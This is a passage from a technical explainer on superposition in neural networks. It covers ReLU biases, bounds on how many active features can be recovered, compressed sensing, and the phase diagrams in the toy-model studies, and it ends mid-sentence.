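| Bias with rescaling | 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Values from Chen and colleagues | 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.016 |

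Adding the bias without lengthening the directions gives a larger error than having no bias, because the shrinkage adds more error than removing the interference eliminates. Lengthening the directions as well halves the error relative to the model without a bias, and the values from Chen and colleagues halve it again. With these values, a small false reading gets through whenever the active feature exceeds about two thirds, but in return only inputs below 0.21 are reduced to zero. The active feature's output is too low for inputs below 0.76 and too high for inputs above it.

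The best threshold rises as the feature directions get closer together. For the square, Chen and colleagues find a length of 1 and a bias of 0, as expected for a layout with no positive overlaps. For the hexagon, where neighbours overlap by half their squared length, they find a length of 1.321 and a bias of −0.618, so the ReLU outputs zero for inputs below about 0.35.

On/off features avoid this problem because they have no intermediate values to shrink. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the method with 50 such features in 25 dimensions, whose directions have length 1 and overlap by +1/7 or −1/7. When six features are active, an inactive feature can receive at most 6/7 of interference, so a bias of −6/7 keeps its output at zero. In their example, all six active features still have positive outputs, and multiplying these by 7/3 brings them close to 1.

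For on/off features that are active at random, Ivanitskiy and colleagues choose the bias

b_i = −½‖W_i‖² − p Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j)

and double the output. The first part puts the threshold halfway between the off and on values, and the second subtracts the average interference. If p is small and the directions have length 1 and add up to zero, every bias is close to −1/2. An isolated active feature then returns about 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. Applied to graded values, the same decoder would lose nearly every input below one half and return only about 0.5 for an input of 0.75.

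### Biases in larger models

In a large model, many small overlaps affect each readout at once. *The Persian Rug* (2024) writes the output in this case as ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b_i). Here a is the signal strength, which corresponds to ‖W_i‖² in Anthropic's model, and ν_i is the interference divided by a. The paper treats ν_i as random noise and moves its average into the bias. The loss then has one part for inputs where feature i is absent and another for inputs where it is present.

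At high sparsity, the inputs where the feature is absent matter most. If a feature is on with probability p = 0.01, it is off 99 times for every time it is on. A constant false reading of 0.1 while it is off adds 0.99 × 0.1² = 0.0099 to the expected squared error. Reading 0 every time the feature has the value 1 would add 0.01, which is almost the same. According to *The Persian Rug*, a model can suppress the error on absent features with a large negative bias or a small signal strength a. If the noise is strong, the model needs at least one of these, which weakens its reading of the features that are present.

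*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports shrinkage of the second kind in a different toy model. The network should return the ReLU of each of 100 features, which share neurons and are each active with probability 0.02. When one feature was active alone, its output rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of the target slope of 1, and the slope was almost the same for all 100 features. The paper attributes this shrinkage to interference, because a smaller response to the active feature also reduces the leakage into the many inactive outputs. In the pentagon, the slope is instead greater than 1, and the bias shrinks the output.

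Filtering distorts a single active feature less in wider layers. If the directions have unit length before rescaling and their largest positive overlap is c, a bias of −c followed by rescaling turns an input v above c into (v − c)/(1 − c). For the pentagon, where c = 0.309, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.28. It becomes 0.48 with c = 0.03, a typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and 0.39 with c = 0.18, about the largest overlap among 10,000 such directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) similarly concludes that, for inputs with one active feature, the squared lengths should be close to 1, the overlaps as small as possible, and the biases slightly negative and about the size of the overlaps.

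Trained models are consistent with this. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared results from Anthropic's model and two later studies of similar models. They found that when features far outnumber dimensions and few are active at once, the learned biases are all close to one small negative constant. Their analysis suggests that the bias an output needs depends on how its feature overlaps with the others, so if the overlaps follow much the same pattern for every feature, the biases are similar too. In a plane the overlaps cannot be small, so the biases of the pentagon and the hexagon are much larger.

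### When a linear readout is enough

A linear decoder fails on the pair W = [1, −1] because the features are independent, but correlated features can make the ReLU unnecessary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a linear model can remove all interference on inactive features if the feature values vary in at most m independent ways, even when there are more than m features.

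For example, take the features "cat", "dog" and "pet", and let the value of "pet" always equal the sum of the other two. Store them in a plane along directions with squared length 2/3, with "cat" and "dog" 120 degrees apart and "pet" halfway between them. The overlap of "cat" with "dog" is −1/3, and the overlap of "pet" with each is +1/3. An input with one cat has the values (1, 0, 1), and the linear readouts are

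cat: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
dog: −1/3 + 1/3 = 0
pet: 1/3 + 2/3 = 1

The two contributions to "dog" cancel. For "cat" and "pet", the signal alone falls one third short of the correct value, and the interference makes up the difference. Apart from their lengths, these directions are the three colour directions with one reversed. That arrangement gave a false reading of 0.5 when a single colour was present, but here the positive overlap helps because of how the features are correlated.

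Real correlations are rarely so exact. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives the example of "December" helping to reconstruct "Christmas" because the words tend to occur together. A ReLU with a negative bias can then remove the remaining interference. The way a ReLU model stores features can also change as the model gets wider. In one experiment, the model used a circular arrangement that relied on correlations, but with six or more dimensions it stored its features as antipodal pairs and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

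Whether the model needs a ReLU also depends on the loss. Anthropic's loss counts errors on all n outputs, most of which should be zero. If it counted only the error on the active feature's output, 100 features could be stored as unit vectors 3.6 degrees apart in a plane. A linear decoder would then have no error on inputs with one active feature, since each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, and the largest output would identify the right feature. But for an input of 1, the outputs of the two nearest neighbours would each be 0.998, and the squared errors on all 99 inactive outputs would add up to 49. An ordinary reconstruction loss would strongly penalise this arrangement. Picking the largest output is also a nonlinear step, so the changed loss lets the model do without a ReLU but leaves the filtering to whatever uses its outputs.

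This limits what the toy model can show about real networks. If later layers need inactive features to read close to zero, something has to filter the interference. But features can overlap much more than Anthropic's loss would allow if later layers still work despite false readings, or if they compare features with one another.

### What the threshold hides

A feature whose output is zero may still affect the hidden vector. In the pentagon with a bias of −0.447, an empty input gives feature 1 a pre-activation of −0.447, and setting feature 1 to 0.2 raises it to −0.158. The ReLU outputs zero in both cases. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports the same effect in all 100 of the trained toy models it tested with antipodal features, where a feature whose output was zero still raised its own pre-activation.

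Raising the bias can recover some of the lost information. With the bias raised from −0.447 to zero, the readout is 0.29 for the input of 0.2 and still zero for the empty input. *Hidden not Deleted* measures how well a restored readout separates inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher readout than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The restored readout scored 0.946 when the feature appeared alone with values between 0.2 and 1, but 0.840 when unrelated features were also active.

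Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the pre-activation does not work. For the pentagon, the output would be 0.158 for the weak input and 0.447 for the empty one, so the feature would seem stronger when it was absent. All 100 antipodal models failed the paper's corresponding test.

The bias adds the same amount to a feature's pre-activation on every input, so it cannot change the order of those pre-activations. Perfect separation is therefore possible only if every input with the feature has a higher pre-activation than every input without it. The pentagon does not meet this condition when two features can be active at once. When features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the pre-activation of feature 1 is −0.171. When only feature 2 is active, with the value 1, the pre-activation of feature 1 is higher, at 0, although feature 1 is absent. Any threshold low enough to detect feature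 1 in the first input therefore gives a false positive in the second.

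## How many features can be active at once

The pentagon fails on many inputs with two active features. Overlaps are smaller in wider layers, so more features can be active before interference causes errors. The limit depends on whether the decoder must handle every combination of active features or only nearly all of them, and on whether it must recover the features' values or only identify which features are active.

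### A guarantee for every combination

Suppose that every feature is either 0 or 1, every direction has length 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ in absolute value. If k features are active, the readout of an active feature is 1 plus its overlaps with the k − 1 others, so it is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. The readout of an inactive feature is a sum of k overlaps, so it is at most kμ. One threshold separates the two groups whenever kμ is smaller than 1 − (k − 1)μ, which is the same as

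(2k − 1)μ < 1

In the ReLU output model, a bias of −kμ on every output then sets all inactive features to zero and leaves all active ones positive.

For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap μ is about 0.18. With k = 3 active features, (2k − 1)μ is 0.9, and with four it is 1.26, which exceeds 1, so the guarantee covers three. If 10,000 directions could be arranged to meet the Welch bound of 0.03, the guarantee would cover 17. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, μ cannot fall much below 1/√m, so this argument never covers many more than √m/2 active features.

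### Why typical inputs do better

The guarantee assumes that all k overlaps have the largest possible size and the same sign. For random directions, each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 1/√m. A sum of k such overlaps has variance k/m, so the interference is typically about √(k/m) in size. With 13 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.11, whereas the worst case, kμ, is 2.3.

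The decoder still has to read all 10,000 features correctly, so the largest interference matters more than the typical one. The largest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, or 4.3 for n = 10,000. With the threshold at 1/2, the decoder therefore usually succeeds as long as √(2 ln n) · √(k/m) is below 1/2, which gives

k < m / (8 ln n)

or 13.6 in the example. The normal approximation also gives the share of inputs on which all 10,000 features fall on the correct side of the threshold.

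| Active features k | Inputs read without any error | Average number of misread features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| 13 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 17 | 54% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 15% | 2 |

Performance declines gradually as more features become active. With 20 active features, most inputs produce at least one mistake, but on average only two of the 10,000 features are wrong. Nearly all of these mistakes are false positives, because inactive features far outnumber active ones.

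The figures in the table are for a fixed number of active features. If each feature is instead active independently with probability 0.0013, the average is still 13, but some inputs have 18 or 20. About one input in six then contains an error.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound of this kind. It allows any feature values between −1 and 1, provided they don't depend on the directions. For a set of k active features chosen before the random directions are drawn, every readout is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

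m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

and the layer contains no other noise. With ε = 1/2, the bound limits the probability of failure for nine active features in the example to about 2 per cent. For 13 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, although the normal approximation puts the failure rate at only 6 per cent. Vompa also compared the normal approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The estimate approached the measured failure rate as failures became rare.

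A badly chosen combination of features can still make an absent feature look active. If the 13 features whose directions overlap most with an absent feature's direction are all active, the absent feature typically reads about 1.35, more than an active feature reads without interference. Such combinations exist for practically every feature, but they are a tiny minority of the roughly 10⁴² ways to choose 13 features from 10,000, so random inputs almost never contain one. An adversary could search for them, and natural data might produce them often if features that regularly occur together happened to have directions that overlap strongly with that of the same absent feature.

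### Recovery theorems for the ReLU output model

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove both kinds of result for ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with on/off features and suitably chosen biases. They count a reconstruction as successful if the output is positive for exactly the active features.

Their theorem for random inputs assumes that each feature is active independently with probability p. It uses the bias formula for random on/off features given earlier. For a tight frame of unit vectors with coherence μ, the model recovers the active set with probability at least 1 − δ if the expected number of active features satisfies

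pn ≤ m ( 1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6 )

When μ is much smaller than 1/log n, the second term has little effect, and the expected number of active features can be of order m/log n. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent terms can deviate from its mean, given the variance of the sum and the largest possible term. The first term in the brackets comes from the variance, and the second comes from the largest overlap.

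The theorem's constants are too conservative to give a useful limit for the example of 10,000 directions. At δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0097, but with a coherence of 0.18 the second is 0.03, so the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even if the directions met the Welch bound, the guarantee would hold only up to an average of 4.7 active features. The theorem is more useful for showing how the limit grows with m than for estimating it in a particular layer.

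Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact, easily computed criterion for the worst case. It uses two sums for each feature i. The first adds the feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features, which gives the highest pre-bias readout the feature can have while absent. The second adds the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps, which gives the most that other features can subtract from its readout while it is present. Some choice of biases recovers every set of up to k active features if and only if, for every i, the two sums total less than ‖W_i‖².

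This improves slightly on the coherence guarantee because few features have several overlaps near the maximum. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical feature's four largest positive overlaps add up to about 0.45 and its three most negative to about −0.34, for a combined size of about 0.8. The chance that this total reaches 1 for any of the 10,000 features is below 1 per cent. With five active features, the total is about 1.01 for a typical feature. The exact worst-case limit is therefore four, close to the three obtained from coherence alone and well below 13.

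When the entries of W are independent standard normal variables, the worst-case number grows at least as fast as √(m/log n) and at most as fast as √m. These bounds hold with probability at least 90 per cent when m ≥ 100 and n ≥ m. Their constants are also loose, so for the example they place the limit between 1 and 107.

For equiangular tight frames, where all overlaps have the same size μ, the result is exact. If n is greater than m + 1, the model can recover every set of up to

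k = ⌊ ⌈1/μ⌉ / 2 ⌋

active features, where the inner brackets round up and the outer ones round down. This is the same limit as (2k − 1)μ < 1, so the simple guarantee cannot be improved for these frames. It is of order √m, without the logarithm.

In the example of 50 features in 25 dimensions, the overlaps are ±1/7, so the limit is three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate recovery with six, but that set is favourable. With only four active, the readout for some feature can be 4/7 when it is absent, if all four overlaps are positive, and 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 when it is present, if its three overlaps are negative. No threshold can separate the two cases. The proof shows that such a feature must exist, because all but at most one of the directions in the frame have a fairly even mix of positive and negative overlaps.

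Worst-case limits can also make a useful arrangement look poor. For example, a layer can store 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions as antipodal pairs. If both members of a pair are active, they cancel, so the worst-case limit is one active feature. But 13 features chosen at random from the 2,000 include a complete pair only about 4 per cent of the time. When no complete pair is active, the ReLU recovers every feature exactly with zero bias, including graded values. The theorem for random inputs does not cover this arrangement either, because its coherence is 1.

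### From active features to their values

A model can identify which features are active without recovering their values accurately. In the random-input theorem, the model doubles the ReLU's output, so its estimate for an active on/off feature is 1 plus twice the interference. Any estimate above 0 counts as success. With 13 active features and random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 around the correct value of 1.

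Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove a version that requires every output to be within ε of the correct value. The condition becomes

pn ≤ m ( ε²/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − εμ/6 )

so an accuracy of 0.1 reduces the permitted number of active features by a factor of at least 100. This version still applies only to on/off inputs.

Graded features are harder to decode because the threshold must lie below the smallest active value as well as above the interference. If some active values can be as low as 1/2 while others are at 1, the decoder can tolerate only half as much interference. Since interference grows like √k, the number of features that can be active at once falls to about a quarter. In Anthropic's data, values can be arbitrarily close to zero, so any positive threshold misses some active features. Missing a feature with value 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, but it is a complete failure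 if the goal is to recover the active set.

If a decoder has found the right set of active features, it can recover their values in a second step. The hidden vector gives m equations for the k unknown values, which have a unique solution if the k active directions are linearly independent. Elhage and colleagues use a similar step in an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they keep the k largest outputs and then solve for values consistent with the hidden vector. A single ReLU layer cannot solve these equations, because they change with the active set.

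### What a single linear map needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to recover every feature to within ε, for every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1. They allow the reading directions to differ from the feature directions.

A width m of order k² log n is enough for k of n features to be active at once while interference stays below a fixed bound ε. If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total interference from k features is at most ε. Random directions meet this condition once m is of order (k²/ε²) log n. The width grows as k² because doubling k requires halving the overlaps, which takes four times as many dimensions.

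The same argument applies to sets of 13 on/off features out of 10,000. The threshold condition requires μ to be below 1/25, and the random construction guarantees this only with about 23,000 dimensions. Giving each feature its own dimension would take only 10,000. If the guarantee must cover every combination, random directions save dimensions only when n is much larger than k² log n.

The lower bound is nearly as large, at order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Its proof starts from Alon's theorem on the rank of matrices with small off-diagonal entries. Garg and colleagues use a slightly more general version to show that, if the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the readout of the other by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one feature to receive this much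 interference from 2k others. At least k of these 2k contributions have the same sign, so activating those k features together produces an error above ε.

A bias and an elementwise activation function make little difference here. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to on/off features that the decoder only has to classify as present or absent. As with the pentagon, a bias and a ReLU cannot separate two inputs if the one without the feature gives the higher readout. They can still greatly reduce the average error, as in the antipodal pair, because rare combinations contribute little to the average.

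### What sparse optimisation can recover

Compressed sensing works with a width of order k log(n/k), even though it also covers every combination and recovers values exactly. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, published the main results in 2006. Of all inputs x' that would produce the observed hidden vector (Wx' = h), the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

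The three colours in a plane show how this differs from a ReLU. With red at 1, green at 0.4 and blue at 0, the ReLU without a bias returned 0.8, 0 and 0. The inputs with the same hidden vector are (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t) for any number t. If values cannot be negative, t must be at least 0, and the sum 1.4 + 3t is smallest at t = 0, which gives the original colour. The method succeeds because it compares complete explanations of the hidden vector rather than single readouts. (The non-negativity constraint is necessary here. Without it, the smallest sum belongs to a wrong answer with a negative value for blue.)

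The restricted isometry property is sufficient for recovery. It requires W to nearly preserve the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. If two different inputs each have k active features, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. If W nearly preserves the length of that difference, W cannot map the difference to zero, so the two inputs have different hidden vectors. A stricter form of the property also ensures that the optimisation finds the right input, even when the hidden vector contains a little noise. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that random Gaussian matrices satisfy the property with high probability at a width of order k log(n/k). For 13 active features out of 10,000, this width is about 86 times a constant.

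Liu and colleagues also point out that such a guarantee does not by itself provide a practical decoder. They trained encoders and decoders together, keeping only the k largest outputs of a linear readout. A score comparing two networks by their recovered features stayed near its maximum at widths above k ln(n/k) and declined at smaller widths. Because the inputs were random, the experiment tested typical combinations of features and does not contradict the quadratic lower bound.

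Shi and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between such bounds to differences in decoder class, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error. The orders below omit constants, including those that depend on the permitted error.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | What it recovers | Width needed for k active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each readout, random directions | Almost all | Active set of on/off features | k log n |
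| Threshold on each readout, Gaussian W | Every combination | Active set of on/off features | k² log n is enough |
| Threshold on each readout, equiangular tight frame | Every combination | Active set of on/off features | k² |
| Any one linear map | Every combination | Values to within ε | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | Exact values | k log(n/k) |

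For a threshold decoder, k becomes k² when the decoder must work for every combination of active features instead of almost all inputs. Sparse optimisation avoids the square because it can use the whole hidden vector to rule out a misleading combination. The result for equiangular tight frames has no factor of log n, but it is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. Such a frame contains at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, so when k is about √m, log(n/k) is at most a constant times log k. The two logarithms in the bound then cancel up to a constant.

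Some decoders lie between a single ReLU and full optimisation. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its contribution from the hidden vector, and repeats on what remains. Each subtraction removes interference that could hide weaker features. Iterative hard thresholding corrects all the estimates together and keeps the k largest after each round. Vompa built a sparse autoencoder around iterative hard thresholding and compared it with one by Costa and colleagues (2025) that uses matching pursuit, on activations from two models with at most 32 active features. For CLIP, which handles images and text, sixteen rounds of iterative thresholding raised the share of explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the explained variance did not improve. Replacing the language model's original activations with the reconstructions increased its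 prediction loss by 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the autoencoder without extra rounds and 0.04 for matching pursuit. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's smaller increase to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can remove first.

A transformer has many layers, so it could in principle carry out several rounds of correction. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this type, but treats it as unknown how far language models rely on them. If they do, a layer could store features that the model itself can recover and a one-step readout cannot. (These widths concern only reading stored features. Computing new ones from them is a separate problem with its own limits.)

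### When the number of active features grows with n

For a fixed k, all of these bounds allow the number of features to grow exponentially with m. But adding features usually makes more of them active at once. At an overlap of 0.1, for example, the random construction guarantees about 2 × 10¹³ directions at the width of GPT-3. If each direction represented a feature that was active on one input in a million, a typical input would have about 20 million active features in 12,288 dimensions.

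Elhage and colleagues take this into account when they apply compressed sensing to their toy model. The model is a restricted recovery algorithm, with one linear map and one ReLU, so it cannot need less width than the best possible algorithm. They start from the lower bound of order k log(n/k) and replace k by the expected number of active features, pn. This gives

m ≥ C · n p log(1/p)

for some constant C. With p fixed, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to m:

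n ≤ m / (C p log(1/p))

The factor 1/(p ln(1/p)) is about 4 at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. These values show how quickly the limit rises as features become rarer, but they don't give the number of features per dimension because C is unknown. Elhage and colleagues interpret the bound in terms of information. An event with probability p has a surprise of log(1/p), and a typical input contains np such events.

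The theorem in the paper's appendix applies only if the model recovers every input with k active features to within a small error and the encoder has the restricted isometry property. The paper's smallest trained models do not meet these conditions, since antipodal features can cancel. Training also minimises average error, so a model can store more features than the theorem's limit if it fails on rare combinations of features.

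Elhage and colleagues welcomed the linear limit because they hoped to find ways of eliminating superposition. They also hoped that the steep rise with sparsity was an artefact of the proof techniques. For on/off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem for random inputs suggests that it is not. With just a bias and a ReLU, a tight frame with sufficiently low coherence can handle an expected number of active features, pn, of order m/log n, so n can be of order m/(p log n). Making features ten times rarer therefore allows nearly ten times as many, as long as such frames exist.

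## When training makes features share dimensions

Training may never find a good arrangement for more than m features, even if one exists. Gradient descent changes the weights only to lower the loss, so an extra feature gets a direction only if storing it removes more error than its interference adds. Whether it does depends on how often features are active and how much each one matters.

### Feature benefit and interference

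Elhage and colleagues begin with the linear model, for which they adapt a formula from earlier work by Saxe and others. Without a bias, and for independent features with mean zero and equal variance, the loss is proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum feature benefit and the second interference. A feature that the model drops adds its importance, I_i, to the first sum, and this contribution falls to zero as the length of the feature's direction grows to 1. Any overlap between two stored features increases the second sum, whether the overlap is positive or negative.

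Two features in one hidden dimension show why a linear model gains nothing by sharing. Let the features have importances 1 and I, and write u and v for the squares of their weights. The loss is then

(1 − u)² + I(1 − v)² + (1 + I)uv

If the model stores only the first feature (u = 1, v = 0), the loss is I. Increasing v slightly from zero changes the loss at a rate of 1 − I, so storing a little of the second feature raises the loss if that feature is less important than the first (I < 1). If the two are equally important (I = 1), the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − u − v)². The model can reach the minimum loss of 1 by giving the whole dimension to one feature or by splitting it between them in any proportion, so sharing neither raises nor lowers the minimum.

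The same holds for any n and m. Because WᵀW has rank at most m, the loss is at least the sum of the n − m smallest importances. A model reaches this minimum by storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest.

A nonlinearity does little to reduce loss unless feature directions overlap. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a model without biases whose activation function is an odd power. Without superposition, the model's lowest loss is of the same order as that of the best linear model.

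### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

For the ReLU output model, Elhage and colleagues group inputs by how many features are active. With p as the probability that a feature is active, the loss becomes

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

where L_k adds up the expected errors for every possible set of k active features. On an empty input, only positive biases cause an error:

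L₀ = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)²

The one-feature term again has a part for feature benefit and a part for interference. Averaging over a value x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives

L₁ = Σ_i I_i E[(x − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x + b_i))²] + Σ_{i≠j} I_j E[ReLU((W_i · W_j)x + b_j)²]

With zero biases, a dropped feature adds I_i/3 to L₁, and a stored feature of length 1 adds nothing to the first sum. Two stored features with a positive overlap c add (I_i + I_j)c²/3 to the second sum. If their overlap is negative, they add nothing.

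L₁ alone therefore favours storing every feature that fits without a positive overlap. Its weight in the loss, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, multiplies both benefit and interference, so changing the sparsity does not change their balance within L₁. Sparsity matters because it changes the weight of L₂ and the later terms, where active features reduce one another's readouts. With 20 features and p = 0.01, fewer than 2 per cent of inputs have two or more active features. At p = 0.1, 61 per cent do, so an analysis based on L₀ and L₁ alone would be misleading.

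Elhage and colleagues add that trained models often divide their features into small groups, and features in different groups do not interfere with each other. Many combinations of features can therefore be active at once without interference, which makes L₁ a better guide than the frequencies alone suggest.

### From dense to sparse inputs

In the main experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained the model at several levels of sparsity, with 20 features in five dimensions and feature i given importance 0.7^i. They used the length of a feature's direction to judge whether the model stored the feature. This length is close to 1 for a fully stored feature and zero for a dropped one. They used the direction's squared overlaps with the other features' directions to judge whether the feature shared its dimension.

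When every feature was always active, the ReLU model behaved like the linear one. It stored the five most important features at right angles, with zero biases, and dropped the other fifteen. The bias supplied the average value of each dropped feature.

As the features became sparser, the model stored more of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. As sparsity increased further, the important features began to share dimensions too. In the sparsest models, every feature was in superposition, and positive overlaps and negative biases appeared. A larger model with 80 features in 20 dimensions, where feature i had importance 0.9^i, went through the same stages.

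*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a later replication, reports 16 or 17 stored features in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20. Antipodal pairs alone could account for at most 10 and 40 of these, because no more than 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. The five-dimensional model is well above its limit, and the 20-dimensional model is only slightly above.

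### When an antipodal pair pays

The case of two features in one dimension also explains the order in which features begin to share. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, with I at most 1. The model can give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and let the second output return its mean, p/2. The error is then I times the variance of the second feature:

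I(p/3 − p²/4)

Or it can store both as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], with zero biases. This pair makes errors only when both features are active, with a mean squared error of 1/6 on each output, so the total cost is

p²(1 + I)/6

Sharing has the lower loss when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, so independent features do not have to be rare for sharing to help. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing it helps only when p is below 0.16, because each collision also degrades the more important feature.

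The threshold depends on the distribution of feature values and on what the model does with a dropped feature. For on/off features of equal importance, Shi and colleagues compare the antipodal pair's error of 2p² with an error of p for a model that always returns zero for the dropped feature, so the threshold is p = 1/2. Returning the mean instead lowers the dropped feature's error to p(1 − p) and the threshold to 1/3.

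In a wider layer, an antipodal pair at right angles to all other features adds the same loss as it does in one dimension, so the formula gives a rough prediction for the model with five dimensions and importances 0.7^i. An extra feature adds the least loss when it is paired with the least important feature that still has a dimension to itself.

| Extra feature | Stored opposite feature | Importance relative to partner | Pays when p is below |
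|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Elhage and colleagues observed this same order, with the most important feature the last to share a dimension. An eleventh feature would need a positive overlap, which fits their observation that positive overlaps and negative biases appear only at high sparsity. The exact thresholds should be treated with caution because the forecast covers only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. A trained model can also adjust its feature lengths and biases, and it may form larger groups before every dimension holds a pair.

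### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off in what they call a phase diagram, by analogy with physics. They trained models with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first and p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram shows whether the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension or had it to itself.

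Beside this is a theoretical diagram showing which of three fixed candidates is best at each point: [1, 0], [0, 1] or [1, −1]. When the second feature is more important, the choice is between dropping the first and sharing the dimension, and the threshold becomes p = 4/(5 + 2I). The three regions therefore meet where the features are equally important and p = 4/7.

In both diagrams, the solution changes abruptly at the boundaries. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change because the losses of two solutions cross. At equal importance, for example, dropping a feature and making features share a dimension both give a loss of 0.109 at p = 4/7. The lowest loss is continuous at that point, but its slope falls from 0.38 to 0.05 as p rises past it.

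They repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. The theoretical diagram for this case includes the two ways of putting two features in an antipodal pair and giving the third its own dimension, but it omits the arrangement in which all three overlap. This omission looks harmless for rare, equally important features. With unit lengths and zero biases, three directions 120 degrees apart have a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair and a dedicated dimension.

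Comparing fixed candidates can miss a better solution. McGrath found one by solving the two-feature case without biases exactly. In his comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, he treats the probability that a feature is zero as a spike in its distribution, and he replaces the ReLU by restricting the integrals to the region where the ReLU's input is positive. He can then solve the integrals to get the loss for every pair of weights.

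Many of the minima resemble the fixed candidates, but some have noticeably different weights. McGrath also found a solution in which both weights are close to 1/√2, so the two features point in the same direction and each output is roughly their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. He calls this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs when features are dense and both are important.

For equal importance, the loss of this solution is p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, so returning the average is always better. The antipodal pair has a loss of p²/3, so it beats the average when p is below 4/7. This is the same threshold as before because a model with biases that drops one feature and returns its mean has the same loss as the confused solution. The ReLU never acts in either solution, so both are effectively linear, and a linear model's loss doesn't depend on how it splits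 the dimension between the two features.

The confused solution also shows that overlapping directions are not enough for superposition. Both features have directions of substantial length, but the model returns only the average of the two features, which explains half the variance of each.

McGrath's calculation also accounts for some blurring in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet. The minimum moves smoothly between some solutions as sparsity changes, although the switch between the antipodal and confused solutions appears to be discontinuous. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and the range of starting weights that lead to the better one can be much smaller. A trained model may then end up in the worse one, so a point's colour in the diagram may depend on the training procedure as well as the loss.

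*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested when features start to share dimensions in larger models, using seven levels of sparsity (S). With as many dimensions as features, every feature had its own dimension at every sparsity level, and the loss was close to zero. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 per cent of features already shared dimensions at S = 0.3. With four or eight times as many, the change to sharing came at a higher sparsity, near S = 0.6.

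The early onset at twice as many features is surprising, because S = 0.3 means p = 0.7, where storing two equally important features as an antipodal pair does not yet lower the loss. But the classification relies on the geometry of the directions, so some of the overlap at this density could be of the confused kind, which does no better than a linear model.

### Why kurtosis matters

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derive a condition for sharing that covers any number of features, though in a different model. The network must compute the weighted sum of squares Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. It maps the n features to m hidden units, then squares each unit and adds the results and a bias. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

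The expected loss depends on the kurtosis of the features, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is high for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Writing it as κ, the loss is

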